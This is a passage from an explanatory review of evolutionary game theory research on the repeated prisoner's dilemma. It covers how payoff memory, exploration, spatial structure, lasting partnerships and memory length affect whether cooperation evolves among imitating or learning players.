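In all four cases, cooperation came close to the level reached when copiers used payoffs averaged over everyone, both at b/c = 3 and at b/c = 10, so copiers don't need a complete or nearly complete record of payoffs.

With two remembered payoffs, a defector usually has to be lucky twice to look successful. If b = 10, c = 1 and games are very long, a cooperator remembers 9 and 9. A defector remembers 10 and 10 if its partner cooperated both times, but averages only 5 if the partner cooperated once. The partner cooperates with probability q each time, so the defector looks better with probability q². Under strong selection, cooperation is safe if q² is below one half, so q can be as high as 0.71, up from 0.5 with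 one payoff. By the same reasoning, three payoffs raise the limit to 0.79, closer to the limit of 0.9 for average payoffs. At b = 3, the limit with two payoffs is slightly higher than with average payoffs, 0.71 compared with 0.67.

In a large population, the limit is exactly the same whether copiers know each player's average payoff over a whole game with one partner or over games with all partners. Every partner a defector meets is equally generous, so one full game gives copiers as much information as many games.

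Remembering a second payoff probably helps mainly by protecting established cooperators. When a few tit-for-tat players live among defectors, remembering two rounds with the same partner adds little, because both rounds usually give the same payoff. But cooperation also came close to the maximum with this kind of memory, so most of the gain presumably came later, when generous players have to resist defectors.

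This explanation requires b to be more than 2c. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, cooperators earn 0.5 per round, while a defector who was lucky in one of two rounds averages 0.75. One lucky round is then enough for the defector to do better, and the limit falls to 0.29, lower than with a single remembered payoff. Remembering more payoffs can thus leave generous players less safe when b is not much larger than c. The simulations with two payoffs used b/c ratios of 3 and 10, so they don't show how much cooperation would evolve when b is below 2c.

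### Why the difference vanishes under weak selection

How much a lucky round matters also depends on how strongly copiers respond to payoffs. Consider the earlier population that plays (1, 0.5), with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. The defector averages 1.65 but shows either 3 or 0 in any one round. The Fermi rule gives these chances that a cooperator will copy the defector:

| Selection strength β | Comparing average payoffs | Comparing the last payoff |
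|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 41% | 46% |
| 10 | 3% | 55% |

When β is small, the chance of copying is close to 1/2 + β/4 × (role model's payoff − own payoff). Doubling the payoff difference therefore doubles its effect, so good and bad luck cancel out over many comparisons and copiers behave as if they knew the average payoffs. When β is large, a lead of 1 already makes copying almost certain. A larger lead adds almost nothing, so luck no longer cancels out.

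The simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues showed the same pattern. Under weak selection, cooperation rates were similar whatever the copiers remembered. As selection became stronger, cooperation increased among copiers who knew average payoffs and decreased among those who knew only the last one. Responding strongly to payoffs therefore helps cooperation only if those payoffs reliably reflect how well a strategy does.

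### Can players copy a strategy they cannot see?

Copiers in these models may know little about payoffs, but they know a role model's exact p and q and can adopt them. Real players would have to infer these values from moves, which Glynatsi and colleagues acknowledge is especially hard for someone who remembers little.

How much this matters probably depends on the stage of the cycle. When tit-for-tat players live among defectors, their moves reveal a lot about their strategy, because they cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. In a fully cooperative population, nobody defects, so copiers can't observe q, the probability that a player cooperates after the other player defects.

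A copier in such a population would have to guess q. Generosity could then change each time one player copied another, whereas in the model it changes only when a new strategy spreads. Defectors could return sooner if copiers mistook reciprocity for unconditional cooperation, but the population could stay strict if copiers assumed that others would retaliate. The simulations can't show which would happen because their copiers never have to guess q.

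### What if players often try something new?

The simulations described so far also assume that a new strategy either takes over or disappears before anyone tries another. The simulations run many orders of magnitude faster this way, because the population never has more than two strategies at once. But Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, point to experiments in which people try new strategies far too often for the assumption to hold.

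In simulations, players revising their strategies sometimes choose one at random instead of comparing average payoffs with a role model. If every revision is random, players cooperate half the time. As random revisions become rarer, cooperation first falls towards zero, then jumps to a very high level when roughly one revision in ten is random. It falls again when random revisions become very rare. With 100 players and reactive strategies, cooperation is highest when 1% to 3% of revisions are random.

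The difference was greatest when cooperation brought only a small benefit. With very rare exploration, players cooperated little if the benefit b was less than twice the cost c. With 1% exploration, they cooperated substantially even below this threshold. Tkadlec and colleagues found similar effects with memory-one strategies and with deterministic memory-two strategies.

To find out why, they limited players to three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1. With b = 1, c = 0.7 and 100 players, nearly everyone defected when fewer than about 0.4% of revisions were random. When between about 2.5% and 6% were random, most players used generous tit-for-tat and the cooperation rate was about 90%.

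Exploration helps at two points in the cycle. When most players defect, it keeps introducing reciprocators, making them more likely to become numerous enough to earn more than the defectors. When most players cooperate, it keeps introducing a few defectors, which puts excessively generous players at a disadvantage. For example, with five defectors in this population of 100, a generous tit-for-tat player earns about 0.03 more per round than an unconditional cooperator. At the selection strength of 10 that Tkadlec and colleagues used, the unconditional cooperator would then copy the other player 58% of the time. Without defectors, the figure would be 50%, and unconditional cooperation could spread by drift.

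Tkadlec and colleagues also replaced always cooperate with a second copy of always defect, and cooperation was then high at all sufficiently low rates of exploration. This supports the explanation of the cycle, because defectors no longer had a population of unconditional cooperators to exploit.

With all three strategies and very rare exploration, a very large population provably spends almost all its time defecting. To escape defection, players must keep copying lower earners until enough of them reciprocate, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the population grows. The chance that a single unconditional cooperator's strategy takes over by drift shrinks only in inverse proportion to population size, so large populations lose cooperation much more easily than they regain it.

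Glynatsi and colleagues repeated their comparison with different rates of exploration when cooperation was very valuable (b/c = 10). Copiers who knew average payoffs cooperated more at almost every rate, so their advantage there did not depend on exploration being rare. The two groups cooperated equally only when nearly all choices were random. The study did not include this check at b/c = 3, where the original difference was smaller.

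Cooperation also depends on which strategies players try. In these models, an explorer is equally likely to pick any strategy, so a defector can become a near-perfect reciprocator in one step. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) tested other plausible patterns, in which some changes of strategy are more likely than others. This reduced cooperation in both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with punishment. Moderate exploration may therefore help less if people mostly try small variations on what they already do.

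Exploration can also affect which kind of reciprocity spreads. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024), players could respond to how a partner had treated them, how the partner had treated others, or how people in general had treated them. Players who mainly imitated often ended up defecting even when conditions favoured cooperation, because many responded to how people in general had treated them and so could punish a partner for what a stranger did. Players who explored new strategies reached stable cooperation by responding to how each partner had treated them.

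## When does learning from neighbours sustain cooperation?

In the populations described so far, anyone could meet and copy anyone else. In 1992, Martin Nowak and the ecologist Robert May gave each player a fixed place and let them play with and copy only their neighbours. Cooperation survived even though players couldn't reciprocate, because each one either cooperated with all its neighbours or defected against all of them.

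### How clusters of cooperators survive

Nowak and May put one player on each square of a large grid, or lattice. The textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* explains what happens in each round:

1. Each player plays once against each of the eight players around them and once against themselves.
2. Each player adds up their payoffs.
3. All players simultaneously adopt the strategy of whoever earned the most among themselves and their eight neighbours.

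A cooperator gets 1 from each cooperator and 0 from each defector. A defector gets 1.85 from each cooperator and 0 from each defector. What a player earns therefore depends on how many cooperators they touch:

| Player | Cooperators they play (including themselves) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator deep inside a block of cooperators | 9 | 9 |
| Cooperator on the straight edge of the block | 6 | 6 |
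| Defector facing that edge | 3 | 5.55 |
| Defector at the corner of a block of defectors | 5 | 9.25 |

A cooperator on a straight edge keeps cooperating because a neighbour further in cooperates and earns 9. The defector opposite earns 5.55, sees a cooperator earning 6, and starts to cooperate, so the block of cooperators grows along its straight edges. But a defector at a corner earns 9.25, more than any cooperator can, so the cooperators around it copy it. Clusters of both kinds keep growing, colliding and breaking up, and about 32% of players cooperate in the long run.

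Whether a cluster of cooperators survives can depend on its shape. In an example from *Spatial interactions on a grid*, a defector earns 1.15 from each neighbouring cooperator, and the grid holds only four cooperators. If they form a square, each earns 4. No defector touches more than two of them, so none earns more than 2.30, and cooperation spreads to the whole grid. If they form a line, the middle two earn 3 each, but the defectors beside them touch three cooperators and earn 3.45, and all four cooperators defect after one round. An L-shaped group moves across the grid indefinitely.

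On a lattice, some cooperators earn more than some defectors, so the ceiling of one half that Foster and colleagues proved for copiers doesn't apply. Copying also has an advantage here over learning alone, because a copier on the edge of a cluster sees that the cooperators inside it are doing well. An introspective player always sees that defecting would earn 0.85 more from each cooperating neighbour and lose nothing elsewhere, except in the game against itself.

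### Lasting partners or overlapping neighbourhoods?

Players on a lattice keep the same neighbours, and their neighbourhoods overlap, so two people who play each other tend to have partners who also play each other or share further partners. Network researchers call this overlap clustering. A well-mixed population has neither fixed neighbours nor clustering, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod (2001), in *The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes*, designed a simulation to find out which one sustains cooperation.

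Their 256 players use reactive strategies, with a third probability for the first move. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. In each period:

1. Every player chooses four others and plays a game of four moves with each. Others choose them too, so a player has about eight games in all.
2. Every player looks at those they met, finds the one with the highest average payoff per move, and copies that player's strategy if the payoff is higher than their own.
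3. Mistakes creep in. Players misjudge who did better 10% of the time. Each of the three probabilities in a strategy also has a 10% chance of changing at random, often by a lot (the standard deviation is 0.4).

Cohen and colleagues chose four moves because that makes cooperation hard to achieve but still possible. They ran each version 30 times, for 2,500 periods each time, and counted cooperation as high when the average payoff exceeded 2.3.

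| Who plays whom | Runs that reached high cooperation | Average payoff in the last 1,000 periods | Time at high cooperation once reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random partners every period | 30% | 1.09 | 1.5% |
| Four neighbours on a lattice | 100% | 2.56 | 99.7% |
| Fixed random partners, four each | 100% | 2.58 | 99.5% |
| Fixed random partners, unequal numbers | 100% | 2.48 | 94% |
| The same, with 10% replaced | 100% | 2.39 | 84% |
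| The same, with 30% replaced | 100% | 2.10 | 40% |
| The same, with 50% replaced | 93% | 1.26 | 6% |

Players who got new partners every period earned little more than the payoff of 1 they would get if everyone defected. Players cooperated most of the time when their partners were permanent, and it made little difference whether those partners were neighbours on a lattice or chosen at random from the whole population. Partners chosen at random seldom share other partners, so most of the cooperation must come from lasting ties.

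In the last three rows, a stranger replaces each regular partner for one period with the stated probability. Cooperation persisted when strangers were rare. At 30%, populations alternated between long stretches of cooperation and long stretches of defection, and at 50% they behaved much like populations with no lasting ties.

Cohen and colleagues mention other simulations in which overlapping neighbourhoods had a small positive effect, and they don't conclude that overlap never helps. They also tried populations of up to 4,096 players and got very similar results.

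In *Beyond Geography*, Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen (2002) then made the comparison with random partners stricter. In the first row of the table, the number of games varies from player to player, which might itself harm cooperation. They therefore gave everyone exactly four partners and reshuffled the whole network every period. The average payoff was 1.10, and only one of the 30 runs rose above 2.3. When the same kind of network stayed fixed, all 30 runs passed 2.3, after 26 periods on average, compared with 24 on the lattice. The payoffs for the lattice and the fixed network are the same as in the 2001 paper, so they are not an independent replication. Axelrod and colleagues wanted to know whether people who deal with each other over long distances can cooperate as well as neighbours in a small town. In their model they can, provided that they keep dealing with the same people.

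### Why a lasting tie is enough

A small example shows how reciprocity can spread through a fixed network without any overlap. Suppose everyone has four partners and always defects, except for two partners who both play tit-for-tat. In a four-move game:

- two tit-for-tat players average 3 per move
- two defectors average 1
- a tit-for-tat player averages 0.75 against a defector, who averages 2.

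Each tit-for-tat player has one tit-for-tat partner and three who defect, so their average payoff is (3 + 3 × 0.75)/4, or 1.31. A defector with one tit-for-tat partner averages (2 + 3 × 1)/4, or 1.25. The six defectors who play with the pair therefore copy the pair's strategy.

There are now eight tit-for-tat players. Each of the six new ones still plays with the person they copied, so they have at least one partner who reciprocates and earn at least 1.31 in the next period. The defectors around them earn 1.25 and then copy tit-for-tat too. This can happen even if a player's partners don't know each other.

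If everyone gets new partners after the first six have switched to tit-for-tat, there are only eight tit-for-tat players among 256 people, and each has about a 90% chance of meeting no one who reciprocates. Those who meet no one score 0.75 on average, while the defectors they play against average 1.25 or more, so they go back to defecting.

Lasting ties also limit defectors. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a defector meets two unconditional cooperators and six tit-for-tat players and earns an average of 2.75. Its eight partners each earn at most 2.72, so they all copy it. If partners are permanent, the defector then faces eight other defectors in the next period and averages 1. If partners change, the defector and its eight imitators can each find new people to exploit.

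Cohen and colleagues call this effect the "shadow of the adaptive future". Axelrod had earlier used "shadow of the future" to explain why repetition helps cooperation within a game, where a player who defects now may suffer for it in later rounds. In the effect Cohen and colleagues describe, the consequences come in later periods, after neighbours have changed their strategies. The players don't foresee these consequences, since they only copy whoever did best.

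The simulations support this account. Cohen and colleagues looked at moments when a population was still mostly defecting but had begun to reciprocate, with an average p between 0.30 and 0.35 and an average q between 0.05 and 0.10. By the next period, the average p had fallen by 0.016 if partners changed and risen by 0.052 if they stayed the same. Players with a high p tended to have partners with a high p when partners were fixed, but not when they changed.

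Populations with changing partners sometimes had short bursts of cooperation, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to chance meetings between two reciprocators. With eight different partners, each of these two reciprocators would average 1.03, which is more than the 1 that defectors get from each other. But a defector who has just played one of them averages 1.125 and has no reason to copy them. A reciprocator would have to meet two others to do better than such a defector. Bursts should therefore be rarer than the explanation implies, though this doesn't affect the simulation results.

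### Playing locally and copying locally

In all these simulations, people copy those they play with, so changing their partners also changes their role models. Finding out which matters more requires varying the two separately.

*The Localisation of Interaction and Learning in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hoffmann and Waring, 1996) reports a series of simulations in which cooperation increased when players learned from those nearby, whereas playing with those nearby had an ambiguous effect. Local learning also seemed to make populations less likely to settle into an equilibrium. *Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann, 2000), a review of research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, describes a later study that also concluded that local imitation, rather than local play, drives cooperation.

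In *Location, Location, Location* (Grim, Wardach and Beltrani, 2006), players on a lattice use the eight simplest reactive strategies, which are deterministic and specify a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. In both versions of the model, they play 200 rounds with each of their eight neighbours. In one version, players on a random 5% of squares then adopt the strategy of the most successful player on the lattice, and always defect takes over. In the other, players copy their most successful neighbour if that neighbour earned more than they did. Always defect spreads at first, but clusters of tit-for-tat then grow and eventually cover the lattice.

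Local play was therefore not enough to sustain cooperation in their model. However, the two versions differ in more than the distance over which players copy. Half of the eight strategies answer a defection with cooperation, so at the start some defector will almost certainly have many neighbours it can exploit. It can earn up to 5 per round from each of them, while players who cooperate with each other earn 3. Choosing one winner from the whole lattice rewards the luckiest defector. A milder form of global copying, such as comparing oneself with one random player, might harm cooperation less.

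Results from studies with other strategies and games differ on what happens when players copy from a wider or narrower neighbourhood than the one they play in. *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* examines a game in which players choose how much to invest in each other. Cooperation disappeared when the two neighbourhoods differed enough in size. When players could copy from further away than they played, cooperators switched to copying successful defectors they didn't play with. When they played with people further away than they could copy, too many defectors exploited the cooperators.

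By contrast, *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) kept the set of partners each player played with fixed and varied the set they could copy. It found that cooperation could increase when the two sets differed. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* found a third pattern. In some of its public goods games, cooperation fell as players could copy from further away, but then recovered or at least stopped falling as the range widened again. When players also played with people beyond their immediate neighbours, cooperation in these games didn't spread.

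These mixed results make it hard to say that the two circles should always coincide. The case for local copying is strongest when players can reciprocate, as in the simulations by Grim and colleagues.

### Judging neighbours by their past payoffs

Copiers on a lattice may also take earlier payoffs into account. In *Short versus long term benefits and the evolution of cooperation*, Brede returned to players who simply cooperate or defect, and gave each four neighbours. In his donation game, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, so the benefit is 1 more than the cost. One player at a time compares themselves with a random neighbour and is more likely to copy a neighbour who has done better, with the probability given by the Fermi function.

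Players judge who is doing better by comparing weighted averages of up to 100 past payoffs. Each payoff counts w times as much as the one after it, where w is the weight. When w is 0, only the present payoff matters. When w is 1, players compare simple averages, and when w is above 1, older payoffs matter more than recent ones.

When copiers looked only at present payoffs, cooperators died out once the cost exceeded 0.021. Cooperation therefore needed a benefit about 48 times its cost, so this lattice gave cooperators little protection. With a weight of 0.99, cooperators survived at a cost of 0.8, where the benefit is only 2.25 times the cost. With a weight slightly above 1, they could dominate at every cost Brede tried, up to 1, where the benefit is twice the cost.

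Brede attributes this to delay. With a cost of 0.8, a cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster of cooperators has three cooperating neighbours and averages 0.55 per game, while the cooperator behind them averages 1. If the one on the edge switches to defection, they get 1.35 and the one behind drops to 0.55. Anyone who compares present payoffs will favour the defector. But if both players have 100 equally weighted payoffs on record, their averages after one round are 0.56 for the defector and 0.995 for the cooperator. If nothing else changes, the cooperator's average will stay higher for the first 35 rounds, during which the defector may well copy them and return to cooperation.

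Glynatsi and colleagues showed that remembering more payoffs helps in well-mixed populations because a single round's payoff may be a poor guide to what a strategy earns. In Brede's model, it helps because a player's record includes payoffs from before they changed strategy. The new defector looks bad partly because of what they earned as a cooperator on the edge, and the cooperator behind looks good because of payoffs from before the defection. The programming error described in the first section created a similar mismatch between strategies and payoffs, but here the mismatch is part of the model. Real people may well judge others by accumulated wealth or reputation in the same way. But if they could tell which payoffs came from which strategy, much of the delay would disappear.

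Brede also let players copy each other's weights along with their strategies. Cooperators ended up averaging payoffs over long periods, while defectors mostly relied on recent ones. When the benefit of cooperation was six times its cost, about 60% of players cooperated. This fell to about 43% when 1% of copying attempts mistakenly produced the opposite strategy with a random weight.

### Which results survive a change in the rules?

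Nowak and May's result depends heavily on details that look harmless. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, changed them one at a time, still with a payoff of 1.85 for defecting against a cooperator:

| Change to the model | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | about 32% |
| 4% of choices are random | about 15% |
| 5% of choices are random | about 3% |
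| Players don't play against themselves | none, apart from a few small clusters |
| Players revise one after another | none |
| Mutual defection pays 0.1 instead of 0 | none, apart from a few small clusters |

The few clusters that survived in two of these cases vanished as soon as some choices were random.

The payoffs along a straight edge explain much of this. In the original model, a cooperator on the edge earns 6, slightly more than the 5.55 earned by the defector opposite, so the cooperators advance. Without self-play, the cooperator earns only 5 and the defector still earns 5.55. With self-play and a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection, the cooperator still earns 6, but the defector gets another 0.6 from playing five defecting neighbours and itself, for a total of 6.15. In both cases, the defector no longer has a reason to copy the cooperator opposite.

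Timing matters because cooperators need to advance together. If a single defector on the edge starts to cooperate, the defectors on either side touch four cooperators instead of three and earn 7.40. No cooperator that the player who switched can see earns more than 7, so that player soon goes back to defecting. When the whole row switches at once, nobody is exposed like this. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance raised the objection about timing in 1993, and later work showed that cooperation in this setting collapses even if only about 15% of players are out of step.

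Self-play may be reasonable if each square stands for a whole population whose members play among themselves, but it makes little sense for individuals. Self-play also helps cooperation on other networks. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025) analyses networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. If that number is more than two but less than half the population, self-play always lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation.

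Cooperation holds up much better when defecting is less tempting. Izquierdo and colleagues reduced the payoff for defecting against a cooperator to 1.3 and made all the changes together, with 5% random choices. Cooperators grew from a quarter of the population to more than half. On a straight edge, a cooperator earns 5 and the defector opposite earns 4.40. A defector who switches to cooperating alone is also safe from being drawn back, because the best-placed cooperator nearby earns 6, while the defectors beside them earn 5.60.

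Cooperation depends less on low temptation when players can reciprocate. Kirchkamp (1995), in *Spatial Evolution of Automata in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, ran about 60,000 simulations in which players could treat each neighbour differently, depending on what had happened between them. Each pair played at random in about half of all periods, and each player revised their strategy at random intervals of 20 to 28 periods. Players kept their memories of past play when a neighbour changed strategy. Cooperation persisted under this irregular timing, but it did not when players had to treat all neighbours alike. Grim and colleagues found that tit-for-tat still took over when a random 1% of players revised at a time.

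Reciprocity also explains why cooperation in the simulations by Cohen and colleagues withstood so many copying errors, while 5% random choices ruined it in Nowak and May's model. A single defector among Nowak and May's cooperators earns 14.80, and all eight neighbours, who earn 8 each, copy it at once. In a four-move game among tit-for-tat players with four partners each, a lone defector averages 2 per move. Its partners lose a little to it but still average 2.44 because their other three partners cooperate, so the defector has reason to copy them rather than the reverse.

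The choice of whom to copy is harder to dismiss as a cause of cooperation. Nowak and May, Cohen and colleagues, and Grim and colleagues all report cooperation among players who copy the best neighbour or partner. Izquierdo and colleagues note that this rule strongly favours cooperation on a lattice. A cooperator on the edge of a cluster can always copy a more successful cooperator inside it, whereas a player who compares themselves with one random neighbour may pick a defector.

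Brede's threshold suggests how much the update rule can matter. When players compared their present payoff with that of one random neighbour, cooperators could survive only if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was at most 1.021, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues still found a majority of cooperators at 1.3, but their players had eight neighbours instead of four, so the update rule was not the only difference. Cohen and colleagues tried several ways of learning, but their 2001 paper describes only copying the best performer, with all players revising at once. There is therefore good evidence that their finding, that lasting ties are enough to sustain cooperation without overlapping neighbourhoods, holds despite copying errors, but less evidence that it holds under other update rules or irregular timing.

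## Does remembering more rounds make cooperation easier to evolve?

Most reciprocators described so far responded only to their partner's last move. Players who also remember their own last move can use win-stay, lose-shift, and players who remember several rounds can tell an occasional lapse from steady defection. Populations often cooperate more when everyone remembers more, but the extra memory gives an individual player a smaller advantage than one might expect, and in some settings it does harm.

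### Remembering one's own last move

In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) calculated how often 100 players cooperate if they copy each other by the Moran process. In their model, games are very long, players make mistakes in 1% of their moves, and new strategies appear rarely.

Deterministic reactive players have only four strategies: always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat, and anti-tit-for-tat, which cooperates only after the partner defected. Under moderate selection, the population spent 62% of its time on always defect. Tit-for-tat players do better than defectors only once there are two of them. But a single unconditional cooperator does better than tit-for-tat players, who keep punishing each other's mistakes, and a single defector does better than unconditional cooperators.

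Players who also remember their own last move have 16 deterministic strategies, each of which would have a share of about 6% if payoffs didn't matter. When cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy at 26%, and always defect fell to 11%. Under strong selection, the share of win-stay, lose-shift came close to 100%.

Win-stay, lose-shift interrupts the cycle in which reciprocators become too generous and defectors return, because players who use it exploit unconditional cooperators. After defecting by accident, they receive b without paying c, so they keep defecting until the next mistake. In the long run they defect in half of all rounds, so with b = 3 and c = 1 they average 2.5 per round and the unconditional cooperator averages 0.5. Two win-stay, lose-shift players earn almost 2 each per round, so unconditional cooperation can't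 spread among them by drift.

Defectors are a greater threat. Against someone who always defects, a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates every other round, so the defector averages b/2 per round. Players who cooperate with each other earn b − c, which is more than b/2 only if b is more than 2c. At higher costs, Baek and colleagues found that always defect was again the most common strategy, at 27% compared with 8% for win-stay, lose-shift.

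When cooperation costs more, players can still resist defectors by returning to cooperation less readily. Suppose that after both players defect, each cooperates with probability x. A constant defector then receives b in a fraction x/(1 + x) of rounds. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, defecting doesn't pay as long as x is below one half. But lowering x also slows recovery from mistakes. At x = 0.5, two players who are both defecting need about six rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, and at x = 0.05 they need about 440. Consistent with this, Baek and colleagues found that such variants raised cooperation at intermediate costs when mistakes were very rare and new strategies often had probabilities near 0 or 1.

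Letting players randomise helped reactive players cooperate when the cost of cooperation was low, because they could then be generous. Among players with one round of memory, it reduced cooperation at low costs, because similar strategies that were easier to exploit or slower to recover from mistakes could replace win-stay, lose-shift. Memory still widened the range of costs at which cooperation did well. Under weak selection, a variant of win-stay, lose-shift was the most favoured strategy up to a cost of about 45% of the benefit, whereas generous reactive strategies were favoured only up to about 25%.

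### Why a longer memory gives no edge over a fixed opponent

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson published an argument that seems to make longer memories pointless. If an opponent's strategy depends only on the last round and never changes, a player who remembers one round can earn whatever a player with a longer memory earns.

This is because a memory-one player can replace the long-memory player by cooperating equally often after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The opponent responds only to the last round, so it behaves as before. Each outcome therefore occurs as often as it did, and both players' average payoffs stay the same.

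For example, a player who repeatedly cooperates three times and then defects once has to keep count. Against tit-for-tat, with b = 3 and c = 1, this player earns −1, 2, 2 and 3 in each cycle, or 1.5 per round on average. The player cooperates half the time after mutual cooperation and always cooperates after the other outcomes that occur. Another player who cooperates with these probabilities needs to remember only the last round and also averages 1.5 against tit-for-tat.

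The argument led many researchers to study only memory-one strategies. But it applies to one fixed opponent, and players in a population meet many. After a round in which the counting player cooperated and the opponent defected, the counting player always cooperates again if the opponent plays tit-for-tat, but only two thirds of the time if the opponent always defects. No single memory-one strategy reproduces both behaviors, so a player might need a different substitute for each opponent.

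Press and Dyson's result implies that a memory-one strategy that keeps cooperation stable against all memory-one invaders also does so against invaders with longer memories. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, also object that this shows only that such strategies exist, not how easily they arise in a population or how long they last.

### Forgiving in proportion

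A similar argument makes some long-memory strategies easier to analyse. If an opponent responds only to my last n moves, I gain nothing by watching theirs, and one of my best replies is to repeat a fixed sequence of moves. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi and colleagues use this to identify "partner" strategies. A player using one is never the first to defect, and their opponent can do no better than to always cooperate.

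With one round of memory, these are the strategies (1, q) with q no higher than 1 − c/b, the generosity limit for very long games. With two rounds, a player has to meet three conditions:

- After two cooperative moves by the opponent, always cooperate.
- After one cooperation and one defection, cooperate with a probability of at most 1 − c/(2b), averaged over the two possible orders.
- After two defections, cooperate with a probability of at most 1 − c/b.

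With b = 3 and c = 1, the last two limits are 83% and 67%. The middle condition comes from an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating. Over two rounds, this opponent loses c once and gains b times the sum of the two cooperation probabilities. Steady cooperation would yield 2(b − c), so alternating is no better if the average of the two probabilities is at most 1 − c/(2b).

Tit-for-two-tats fails this test because it always cooperates after a single defection. An opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting receives 3 every round but loses 1 only every other round, so it averages 2.5 instead of the 2 it would get by always cooperating.

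If players only count defections, the rule extends to any length of memory. After k defections in the last n rounds, they should cooperate with a probability of at most 1 − (k/n)(c/b). With three rounds of memory and the same payoffs, the limits are 89%, 78% and 67% after one, two and three defections.

Glynatsi and colleagues simulated 100 players who copy each other by pairwise comparison and occasionally try a random strategy. With b = 2c, the strategies that resisted the most newcomers met the conditions. Across the costs and selection strengths tested, cooperation was high only when partner strategies were common. Players cooperated more when they remembered more rounds, up to three.

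The gain was much smaller when players could only count defections and ignored their order. This is surprising because the three conditions don't depend on order. But random exploration produces players who cooperate after two cooperative moves with a probability close to 100%, such as 99%, rather than with certainty. Among these players, those who immediately punish a defection resist newcomers better than those who wait a round.

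### More ways to sustain cooperation

Longer memories could help by making stable cooperation easier to find by chance. Stewart and Plotkin tested this in repeated public goods games. They drew a million random strategies that produce full cooperation when everyone uses them, and a million that produce full defection, and checked how many of each could keep out 100,000 random newcomers. As memory grew, stable cooperative strategies became more common relative to stable defecting ones.

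They attribute this to the effects of punishment. In a cooperative population, players with longer memories can punish a rare defector more effectively, which greatly lowers the defector's payoff. In a defecting population, players can "punish" a rare cooperator only by defecting, which they would do anyway.

By contrast, larger groups made cooperation harder to evolve. Each contribution is shared among all players, so a contributor in a larger group gets less of it back, and punishment also becomes less effective. When a single group contained the whole population, almost no cooperative strategy was stable.

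Stewart and Plotkin also let memory length evolve, in a population of ten that started with one round of memory. Contributing cost 1 and produced 1.2 for the group to share. With two players, this is equivalent to a donation game with a benefit 1.5 times the cost. In the two-player games, defectors dominated at first, but memories lengthened, cooperators took over and average payoffs rose by a factor of five to ten. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defectors stayed in the majority.

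Memory grew even though it gives no advantage against a stable strategy, because populations don't keep stable strategies forever. Players drift to other strategies that look the same until someone exploits them, and newcomers with longer memories were, on average, better at taking over at such moments. In two-player games, an intermediate length of memory evolved even when remembering substantially reduced payoffs.

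### When players differ in how much they remember

In a different model, players with shorter memories often did better. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of introspective players, each limited to a fixed type of strategy. For example, one player might choose among all memory-one strategies and the other only among reactive ones.

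With b = 1, c = 0.6 and a selection strength of 10, the first player in each pairing earned the following on average:

| | Other player is memory-one | Other player is reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Player is memory-one | 0.154 | 0.106 |
| Player is reactive | 0.184 | 0.140 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A reactive player earns more than a memory-one player against either type, but two memory-one players earn more than two reactive ones. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma. When they let the more successful types spread through a large population, memory-one players disappeared whenever the selection strength was 10 or less. They persisted only when selection was stronger and cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly.

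The cause seems to be how players search for strategies. A random memory-one strategy consists of four random probabilities, so it usually produces a middling rate of cooperation. A random reactive strategy has only two, so it more often defects almost all the time, which is useful when cooperation is hard to sustain. Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation by giving reactive players averages of random numbers, which made extreme strategies rarer. Memory-one players then outperformed reactive players at every cost of cooperation. When reactive players instead received the more extreme of two random numbers, they kept their advantage.

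Long memories spread in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, where players copied each other while strategies and memory lengths evolved together. They often lost in the other model, where players learned from their own payoffs and their memory length stayed fixed while they learned. Because the two models differ in several ways, comparing them doesn't show which difference matters.

### Groups of two

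Memory had a much larger effect in populations divided into small groups. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) compared deterministic strategies that remember one round with those that remember three.

In a well-mixed population, remembering three rounds instead of one made little difference and sometimes reduced cooperation. With eight players and a benefit six times the cost, cooperation was close to 100% with one round of memory and about 80% with three. With one round, nearly everyone used win-stay, lose-shift, and the only players who could exploit it did badly with each other. With three rounds, some players could exploit it and still cooperate among themselves. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, players with three rounds of memory also struggled to cooperate.

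This seems to conflict with the gains that Glynatsi and colleagues found. One likely reason is that their players could randomise, so those who remembered only one round lacked the nearly unbeatable form of win-stay, lose-shift. Murase and Baek's players, by contrast, had little room to improve when the benefit of cooperation was high.

Murase and Baek then divided the population into 1,000 pairs. Players played only with their partner and usually copied their partner, but occasionally copied someone from another pair. Players who remembered one round cooperated at an intermediate rate, while those who remembered three rounds cooperated almost all the time, even when the benefit was low.

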